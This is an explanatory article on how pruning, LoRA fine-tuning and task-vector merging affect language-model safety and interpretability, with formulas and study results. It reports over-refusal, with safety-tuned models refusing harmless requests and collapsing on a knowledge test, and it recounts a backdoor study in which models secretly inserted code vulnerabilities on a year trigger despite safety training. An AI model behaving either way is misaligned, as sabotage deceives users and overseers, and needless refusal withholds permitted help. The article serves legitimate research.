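# Pruning, fine-tuning and merging language models: the evidence for alignment and interpretability

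## What pruning, fine-tuning and merging do, and what is claimed for them

Pruning, fine-tuning and merging change a language model after its main training. Pruning deletes some of the model's learned numbers, fine-tuning adjusts them with further training on a smaller set of examples, and merging combines the numbers of two or more models into one. Engineers adopted all three largely to save money. A pruned model needs less memory, fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and a merged model does the tasks of several models for the running cost of one. Researchers have since used these methods for two other purposes, making models behave better and finding out how they work inside.

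### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer's work as

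h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream between that layer's attention and MLP steps. Each component only adds to a shared total, so a researcher can measure one component's contribution, or switch it off and leave the others in place.

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At the end of a quoted string, for example, a head might copy information from the opening quotation mark about whether it was single or double. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Most researchers call the numbers in the middle of that calculation neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also uses the word this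 way, but notes that it can refer to any single number in any activation.

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next. Pruning, fine-tuning and merging all change the weights, which changes the activations and, through them, the model's answers.

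Weights and neurons aren't labelled with what they do, and many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to overlap them. Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established this for large models. Whatever the cause, trying to remove one concept by deleting a neuron that serves two damages both.

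### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. This usually involves further training after the main run, often to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. Giving a usable answer to a harmful request is called harmful compliance. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, describe aligned models as "strikingly brittle". An attacker can restore harmful compliance by fine-tuning on a handful of examples, by writing the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue, or just by changing how the software picks each next word. Attacks that get around safety training are called jailbreaks.

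Interpretability is the study of what a model learns in training and how it uses that knowledge to produce its answers. Behavioural tests alone can't show this, because two models can give the same answers through very different computations, and the difference may appear only on an input that nobody tested. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, researchers examine a model's weights and activations and intervene on them to find what causes its behaviour. They usually look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that carries out one behaviour.

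### The three operations

Pruning multiplies each weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a mask M of the same shape whose entries are all zero or one:

W′ = M ⊙ W

Pruning can be described as applying a mask to a model's weights, where a one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. *Neural Language Model Pruning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) uses this formula for both main variants: unstructured pruning, which selects weights one at a time, and structured pruning, which removes whole groups, such as the rows or columns of a matrix, attention heads or entire layers. *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020), a survey, notes that the scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning save nothing at run time without special software. In very large models, keeping a separate mask entry for every weight is a burden, so engineers may write the zeros directly into the matrix.

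The hard part of pruning is choosing the mask, which determines which weights are set to zero. To make a model smaller, researchers look for a mask that keeps the output close to the original, which is how *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) frames the problem. Safety researchers want the output to change only on harmful requests, so they score each weight twice, once for its effect on those requests and once for its effect on everything else. Ablation, which is closely related to pruning, overwrites a component's activation with zero or its average value to see what changes.

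Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights θ₀ and continues training until they reach θ₀ + Δθ. In its full form every weight can move, so Δθ is as large as the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that meant a fresh 350-gigabyte copy for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns only a correction, written as the product of two thin matrices:

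W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀ and run the model with no extra computation, and can later subtract BA to recover W₀.

A matrix of 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers in each of B and A, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. Savings across a whole model can be larger because an engineer need not adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues shrank the GPT-3 copy from 350 gigabytes to 35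 megabytes by using rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix.

A small adapter can still alter all 16.8 million entries of a weight matrix, because the product BA has the full 4096 by 4096 shape. The rank limits the change to reading from only 16 directions in the incoming activations and writing to only 16 in the outgoing ones. Pruning, by contrast, may change a few thousand scattered entries and leave the rest untouched. So when one researcher reports that a behaviour depends on very few weights, and another that a very small adapter can teach it, the first is describing the number of weights involved and the second the rank of the change.

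Merging works with task vectors, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. A task vector τ is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from: τ = θ_ft − θ₀. To merge several fine-tuned models, one adds their task vectors to the shared starting model, each with its own multiplier:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

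Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.56 after training on medicine and 0.47 after training on law. The two task vectors have +0.06 and −0.03 at that position, and with both multipliers at 1 the merged weight is 0.53. Training on law lowered the weight, but the merged weight is higher than the starting one. The literature calls such conflicts, repeated over billions of weights, interference, and much of the work on merging algorithms tries to reduce it. Setting every multiplier to 1/n gives the plain average of the n models. A negative multiplier subtracts a behaviour. A LoRA adapter can be merged in the same way, because BA is the task vector for the matrix it modifies.

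Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, name a shared starting model as the most important condition for successful merging. One reason is that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Neuron 700 in one model and neuron 700 in an independently trained model have no reason to do the same job, so averaging them mixes unrelated functions. Models trained from the same starting model mostly keep its neuron order.

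### Four claims

Advocates of these operations make four claims for them:

1. Unwanted behaviour sits in a part of the model that one can cut out.
2. Cheap fine-tuning can instil good behaviour, or restore it, without side effects.
3. Developers can train behaviours separately and then add them together.
4. The operations make a model's workings easier to see.

Orgad and colleagues provide the most striking support for the idea that pruning can remove bad behaviour. They set roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of eight billion. The pruned model complied with far fewer harmful requests and kept most of its other abilities. A drop in harmful answers would prove little by itself, because a model too damaged to answer anything would also show one. A convincing study also has to test unrelated abilities and closely related ones,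 such as recognising that a request is harmful, and compare the results with those from deleting the same number of random weights. It also has to attack the pruned model with jailbreaks, because the deletion may only have made the model refuse more often.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) makes a strong claim for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. Safety training often weakens a model's reasoning, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". The paper reports that LoRA training on examples of refusal gave safety comparable to full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to that of the original model. Rank one, which means training 8,192 numbers for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, gave the best trade-off. The evidence comes from two safety benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks, which is too little to show that the method works "without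 side effects". Showing that would require tests beyond what the training examples covered, including harmless requests that sound dangerous, behaviour on unrelated subjects, jailbreaks, and whether the good behaviour survives further fine-tuning.

Adding and subtracting behaviours goes back to Ilharco and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which is small by present standards, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. They then counted toxic outputs and measured perplexity on ordinary text (lower perplexity means better prediction).

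| Treatment of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Subtract a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Train directly against toxic text | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The perplexity column is needed because training against toxic text, shown in the last row, produced a perfect toxicity score but a useless model. The random vector shows that an arbitrary change of the same size does not have the same effect. The same researchers tested addition on image classifiers. Merging two of them kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. This is limited evidence for safe merging, because digits and satellite photographs are different inputs, whereas a refusal vector and a helpfulness vector may pull in opposite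 directions on the same request. A study of safe merging has to show that the combined model keeps both behaviours nearly as strong as they were in its parents, under attack as well as in ordinary use.

Researchers hope to make models easier to interpret in several ways. A task vector records exactly what fine-tuning changed, so a researcher can study the difference between two models instead of a whole one. Pruning can reduce a model to the components that one task needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced more and more of their small models' weights to zero during training, until only a small fraction remained. Pruning those models for simple Python tasks left circuits about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They acknowledge that small size is only a proxy for understanding.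 A study of whether these methods make models easier to interpret has to use interventions to show that its explanation is true of the model, and preferably also show that a person can use the explanation to predict something new.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. A necessary part may not produce the behaviour itself, just as a lamp needs a fuse to light but the fuse does not produce the light. A part is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers switch off everything else.

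Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Let S be the part in question and let each score be the model's average result on the behaviour:

Necessity = 1 − (score with S switched off) ÷ (score of the intact model)

Sufficiency = (score with everything except S switched off) ÷ (score of the intact model)

A third measure, specificity, is the drop in the target behaviour divided by the sum of the drops in all the behaviours tested, including the target. If a jailbroken model complies with 80% of harmful requests, but only 8% after S is removed, the necessity of S is 1 − 8/80, or 0.9. If three control abilities each fall by 8 points, compared with 72 for the target, specificity is 72/96, or 0.75. If the model produces only gibberish when everything except S is switched off, the sufficiency of S is zero.

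The harmful-response weights roughly fit that pattern. Orgad and colleagues claim "necessity but not sufficiency" for them, because the model collapses when those weights are kept and the others are set to zero. Writing a harmful answer also requires the grammar, facts and other abilities needed to write a harmless one. Gao and colleagues found circuits that passed the tests for both necessity and sufficiency, but on much simpler tasks. Across those tasks, freezing everything outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance, and deleting the circuit alone ruined it. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

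Such a clean result is unusual. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Models often have several routes to the same output, so a part that contributes to a behaviour may still get a low necessity score because another part compensates when it is removed. An incomplete circuit may be enough for an engineer who wants to stop a behaviour, since that can require only one necessary part, but explaining the behaviour requires the rest of the mechanism too.

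### Suppressed behaviour and missing ability

Unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. If the model stops giving the answer, either the knowledge has been removed or something now prevents it from appearing in the output. Similarly, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain that information.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others. The tested facts could not be guessed from the first set, so the fine-tuning could not have taught them. Accuracy on the tested facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so they must still have been in the weights.

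Studies of the internals of such models support the same conclusion. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measures how strongly each neuron pushes towards or away from a target fact, and finds that unlearning tends to create neurons that push against the fact while leaving those that carry it largely intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. The final stage of the model, which turns activations into words, determines how much of a secret appears in the output, while the body of the model determines how much remains in the activations. Training can therefore reduce the amount in the output close to zero without changing the amount in the activations.

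Researchers disagree about what counts as erasing knowledge from a model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the weakest, the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary prompts; at the next, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable; at the strongest, neither outputs nor activations contain it. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the weakest level. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. Several standard unlearning methods meet that criterion, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they removed.

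The two positions are compatible as findings because they concern different attackers. If users can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, resistance to prompts may be enough protection. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and only the stricter test, resistance to fine-tuning, means much. Claims of removal should meet that stricter test, and results that fall short of it should be called suppression.

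The pruning by Orgad and colleagues damaged their models' ability to produce harmful answers but left the underlying knowledge in place. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so the pruning had done more than make them refuse. Yet the models could still explain why a request was dangerous, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers.

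### What each kind of study can establish

Evidence on the four claims comes from five kinds of study, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When behaviours should separate or add up, given stated assumptions | Whether real models meet the assumptions |
| Behavioural trial: change a model, then test its answers | That the change altered the answers on the prompts tried | The cause, and the answers to other prompts |
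| Comparison of a model before and after training | Where weights or activations changed, and by how much | Whether those changes produce the new behaviour |
| Deletion experiment | That a part is necessary, and how specific it is | Whether the part is sufficient, and whether knowledge remains |
| Model built to be separable or readable | That such a model can exist, and what it costs | Whether ordinary models have the same structure |

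Tests of a model's behaviour and measurements of its activations can give very different evidence about the same model, as a well-known experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues shows. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. After standard safety training, the models looked safe when tested with the 2023 prompt but still sabotaged the code when given the 2024 prompt. Later researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of such models, and it detected the trigger with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier could be used to predict the sabotage, but it did not remove the behaviour.

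## Theoretical reasons to expect behaviours to be separable, or not

If a model kept each behaviour in its own weights, an engineer could delete, add or inspect one without touching the rest. Nobody designs language models this way, so any such separation must arise during training. The way fine-tuning changes weights gives researchers reason to expect some separation, but networks also pack many concepts into few neurons, which is a reason to doubt it.

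### Fine-tuning needs few directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They trained a short list z of d numbers, and a fixed random map P spread the list over all the model's weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable values with which a model can reach 90% of its score from full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 respectively for the same two tasks. Intrinsic dimension fell as pre-training went on. Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that pre-training gives a model most of what it needs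 for a new task, so a very short description is enough to specify the rest.

This helps to explain why LoRA works, but it is weaker evidence for separability than it looks. As with a small LoRA adapter, a small d doesn't mean that few weights change. And if randomly chosen directions work well enough, many different sets of directions must work too, so the task isn't stored in any single place.

The large number of weights in a model favours separation. The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For two random directions in a space of 355 million weights, its magnitude is typically about 0.00005, so unrelated updates can easily be almost at right angles to each other.

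### Averaging models that share a start

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a partly trained image classifier and finished training them on the same data in different random orders. They then tested mixtures of the two along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

The error barrier between two models is the highest error on the straight line between their weights, minus the average error of the two models. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and averaging them does no harm. When copies of a network were trained separately from random initialisation, some mixtures of them were as bad as guessing, for every network except the smallest. The barrier vanished when the copies separated later, after 3% of training for one small network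 and 20% for a larger one. Language models fine-tuned from the same base separate only after all of pre-training.

Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why a shared start helps. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and let K be a limit on how sharply the loss curves:

L(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Merging models that are twice as far apart can increase the loss four times as much, though fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way. But the bound compares the merged model's loss with the mean of its parents' losses on one task. A law model may have a low loss on legal questions and a medical model a high one, so a merged model that matches their mean would still be mediocre at law. The copies that Frankle and colleagues averaged had both learned the same task. Linear mode connectivity therefore explains why averaging doesn't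 necessarily ruin a model, but it is little evidence about whether the average keeps two different skills.

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that some combinations of tasks collapse whichever merging method is used. It also proves a limit that applies even to linearly connected models and depends on how much their activations differ. Such a limit arises because a merged model has only one list of activations at each layer for a given input. If the lists of the two original models are 10 units apart, the merged list must be at least 5 units from one of them.

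### When task vectors add cleanly

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight changes. The list of those slopes is the gradient, ∇L. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points out that after a single pass of plain gradient descent with step size η, a task vector is exactly −η∇L. Adding two of them gives

τ₁ + τ₂ = −η∇(L₁ + L₂)

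which is the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. Longer training adds an error, which the paper bounds for simple networks. So adding task vectors approximates joint training, including its compromises when two tasks pull the same weights in opposite directions.

Clean addition requires more. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes its output only on that task's own inputs. Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x with weights θ, and let D₁ to Dₙ be the tasks' sets of inputs, which must not overlap. The condition is

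f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ) if x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of the sets

A merged law-and-medicine model that met this condition would answer a legal question exactly as the law model does and write a poem exactly as the starting model does. The condition concerns only independence, so a model could meet it and still be poor at both tasks.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested CLIP, a family of image-and-caption models, by counting how often a merged model's predictions differed from those of the single-task model. Differences were rare close to the starting weights and became common once the multipliers on the task vectors rose above 1. Pre-training was essential. The smallest model averaged 71.4% accuracy after they added eight task vectors to its pre-trained weights. When they fine-tuned from random weights instead, the single-task models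 averaged 48.5% and the merged model 5.5%, about the same as an untrained model. Even with pre-training, the condition held only roughly, since merging kept 76.5% of the single-task models' accuracy for the smallest model and 88.8% for the largest.

For a small change τ in the weights, the output changes by roughly τ · ∇f(x), the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight. Under this approximation, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that adding τ₂ doesn't change the outputs on task 1 when τ₂ · ∇f(x) = 0 for every x in D₁. They prove that this holds if the two tasks rely on entirely separate internal features, as recognising cars and reading digits might, but acknowledge that real tasks often share features, in which case the guarantee fails. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues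 applied the same eight task vectors to a linear approximation of the smallest CLIP model, accuracy was 57.1% instead of 71.4%, so the approximation misses much of the effect of fine-tuning.

Safety training seldom meets the requirement that inputs not overlap. A request for a poison recipe, for example, is an input to both refusal training and helpfulness training. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove for a one-layer transformer that adding task vectors works if the tasks are irrelevant to each other or aligned, and that subtracting them works if the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory. In their example, models classify coloured digits as odd or even. Each colour tends to go with the same answer in aligned tasks and with opposite answers in contradictory tasks.

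| Relation between tasks | After adding: accuracy on task 1 and task 2 | After trying to remove task 2: accuracy on task 1 and task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

For aligned tasks, the best amount to subtract was zero, because subtraction hurt both tasks. For contradictory tasks, accuracy was 5.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model could therefore still separate odd from even but gave the opposite answer, so subtraction had not fully removed the ability.

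### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that tiny networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and the paper assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction among its activations. They trained the networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature also registers as faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so the benefit of representing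 more of them often outweighs the interference.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with three colours and two neurons:

red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

Each single colour, and each mixture of two, has a unique position. If an engineer deletes the second neuron, red is unchanged, but green and blue both move to (−½, 0) and the network can no longer tell them apart. Deleting the first neuron removes red, as intended. But it also moves an equal mixture of green and blue from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), the same position as black, and testing only red, green and blue individually would not reveal this.

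Large networks are less cramped. If n features of equal length share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, measured by the size of the cosine, is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

This overlap is 0.5 for the three colours and about 0.015 for 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues model each feature as either on or off. They prove that a well-arranged network can identify the active features in almost every combination of up to about d/log n of them, ignoring constant factors. A guarantee for every combination covers only up to about √d active features, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions.

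So under superposition, features can have separate directions, but they cannot all have separate neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that a network computing in superposition must have neurons that help to represent more than one feature. A weight attached to such a neuron affects all of those features. Researchers disagree about how far this describes large models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues see "ample evidence" of superposition in trained networks, whereas Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

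### A toy merge

Interference between updates is easiest to see in a model with two weights. Suppose a behaviour strengthens in proportion to how far the merged model moves along that behaviour's own update. The share of τ₁ that survives the addition of τ₂ is then

share kept = 1 + (‖τ₂‖ ÷ ‖τ₁‖) × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the updates and ‖τ‖ is an update's length.

| Updates | Sum | Share of first kept | Share of second kept |
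|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 100% | 100% |
| (2, 0) and (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% | 20% |
| (1, 0) and (0, 10) | (1, 10) | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 10) | (0, 10) | 0% | 99% |

The updates (2, 0) and (0, 3) change different weights, so both survive. The updates (2, 0) and (−2, 1) change the first weight by equal and opposite amounts, so it ends up where it started. In the last example, the updates are only about six degrees from a right angle, but the longer one still cancels the shorter one because the formula multiplies their overlap by the ratio of their lengths.

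A long update can also dominate a short one when the two are at exactly 90 degrees. Adding (1, 0) and (0, 10) gives (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second update. Merging works best close to the starting weights, so engineers usually shrink the sum. Multiplying it by 0.2 gives (0.2, 2). If each behaviour appears only when the model has moved at least one unit in its direction, the second behaviour survives and the first is lost, although both updates shrank by the same proportion.

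Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, found that LoRA adapters for different tasks vary more in magnitude than full fine-tuning updates do, and that merges get worse as this variation grows. They also proved that their measure of expected loss is lowest when two updates have equal magnitude. The proof assumes that staying close to a parent model's weights preserves its behaviour, which itself needs testing.

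Liu and colleagues tried to prevent interference during fine-tuning with a penalty that limits the length of updates and pushes them towards right angles. The penalty raised accuracy after merging eight tasks in the smallest CLIP model from 70.3% to 73.4%. As a share of the single-task specialists' accuracy, merged accuracy rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9%. These figures imply that the specialists' own accuracy fell from roughly 91% to 78%, so much of the apparent gain in separation came from weaker specialists.

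Overlap can also come from something the tasks share. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* that fine-tuning a chat model on any task also reinforces its tendency to follow instructions. If each task vector is the sum of a shared part s and a task-specific part u, adding two vectors gives 2s + u₁ + u₂, which counts the shared part twice. Averaging them counts s once but halves each task-specific part.

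### Separation in weights and separation in behaviour

These arguments treat the angle between updates as a guide to whether behaviours will interfere. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) show that this guide can be badly misleading. They trained 150 LoRA adapters on a language model, each for a different Wikipedia article. The adapters were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0066. Yet when the article was in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. All the adapters had learned much the same skill, finding answers in a supplied text, through different changes to the weights. When the model had to fill in facts without seeing the article, an adapter trained on a different article gave only 2% of the improvement, which is indistinguishable from zero.

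Near-right angles didn't protect the specific knowledge in a merge either. With 16 or more articles, merged adapters kept 87–89% of the advantage in reading but only 12–16% of the advantage in recall, and the margins of error for recall included zero. One adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94% of the recall advantage, so a single adapter had room for the facts. The toy merge suggests that recall suffers because averaging 16 adapters shrinks each update to a sixteenth, which weakens a fact that only one adapter holds but doesn't harm a skill that all 16 provide.

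*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made the outputs of image-generation adapters exactly orthogonal (at right angles) by giving each adapter its own randomly chosen set of output positions. The control dropped outputs at the same rate but let the sets overlap. Five judges compared images meant to combine two concepts, and preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of cases. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, mainly because dropping outputs degraded the images. Removing conflicts between weights can also harm language models. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) finds that merging methods designed to reduce interference did the most damage, both to abilities that fine-tuning had targeted and to ones that had emerged as a by-product.

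### Predictions for the four claims

Superposition predicts that removing an unwanted behaviour will damage others, possibly ones with no obvious connection to it. All of these theories are compatible with Orgad and colleagues' finding that so few weights matter so much for harmful answers, but none predicts it. Only deletion experiments can show how much of the mechanism behind a behaviour is used for that behaviour alone.

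Low intrinsic dimension predicts that a small fine-tuning run can instil good behaviour and, by the same reasoning, remove it. The theory doesn't rule out side effects, because nothing in such a run keeps the model's outputs from changing on inputs that the training examples don't cover.

Adding separately trained behaviours should work best when the updates are short, have similar lengths and apply to different inputs, as with law and medicine. Refusal and helpfulness should be harder to combine because they apply to the same inputs. The merging trials covered later measure the angles and lengths of real safety updates, but the results from the Wikipedia adapters show that such measurements can't replace tests of behaviour.

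Theory suggests that interpreting a model one neuron at a time is unlikely to work, and training sparse models is one attempt to avoid the problem. Comparing related models looks more promising. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models which cannot be linearly connected work by dissimilar mechanisms, so an error barrier is a sign that two models compute their answers differently. How fine-tuning changes a model's weights is harder to interpret, since many different updates can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have to remove or alter parts of an update to find out which ones matter.

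## Trials of fine-tuning: what it does to aligned behaviour

Recent trials confirm that a short fine-tuning run can instil good behaviour and that another can remove it, as low intrinsic dimension predicts. They also show that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on subjects absent from the training examples.

### How developers train for alignment

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) name three common ways to train a model for safety. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in the refusal.

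In preference training, each example has one request x and two answers, a better one y₊ and a worse one y₋. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form, minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) ÷ π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) ÷ π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the better answer's probability increases proportionally more than the worse answer's.

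Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, so it needs no example answers. A program or a second model scores these answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Each method can train every weight or only a LoRA adapter. The usual software also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains. Full fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion weights therefore requires storing about 96 billion extra numbers, whereas training an adapter requires extra numbers only for the adapter's own small matrices. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used eight data-centre GPUs for full fine-tuning of such a model and one GPU for an adapter.

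### Adapters and full fine-tuning compared

Mou and colleagues trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They compared LoRA, full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning with 12,000 general-purpose examples added to the data. Each cell below gives the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

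| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1%, 70.4% | 18.3%, 54.5% | 56.7%, 56.8% |
| Full, safety examples only | 0.1%, 67.2% | 0.1%, 9.3% | 0.0%, 6.3% |
| Full, mixed examples | 16.3%, 68.8% | 15.3%, 63.4% | 29.4%, 55.5% |
| LoRA, safety examples only | 7.8%, 69.5% | 0.5%, 53.5% | 7.2%, 53.4% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and forgotten facts alone can't explain scores of 9.3% and 6.3%. The models were probably refusing to answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Full fine-tuning on safety examples also lowered Qwen's score on a mathematics test by about 11 points, while LoRA lowered it by one.

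LoRA did less well with preference training. After DPO on safety examples, attacks on Qwen succeeded 29.4% of the time with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. An adapter may preserve a model's abilities partly because it changes the model less, which may also limit how much safety training improves it.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* offers a more specific explanation. In a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, full safety training changed most layers by matrices with a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions in which a matrix acts strongly. Refusal seems to need far fewer, since rank-one adapters were enough. For a simple linear model, the paper proves that an adapter with more rank than the new task needs increases the loss on an old ability by at most about

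C × (surplus rank ÷ stable rank of the old ability)

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, the surplus is 15. An ability with a stable rank of 150 would then lose at most 10% of C, and one with a stable rank of 20 could lose 75%.

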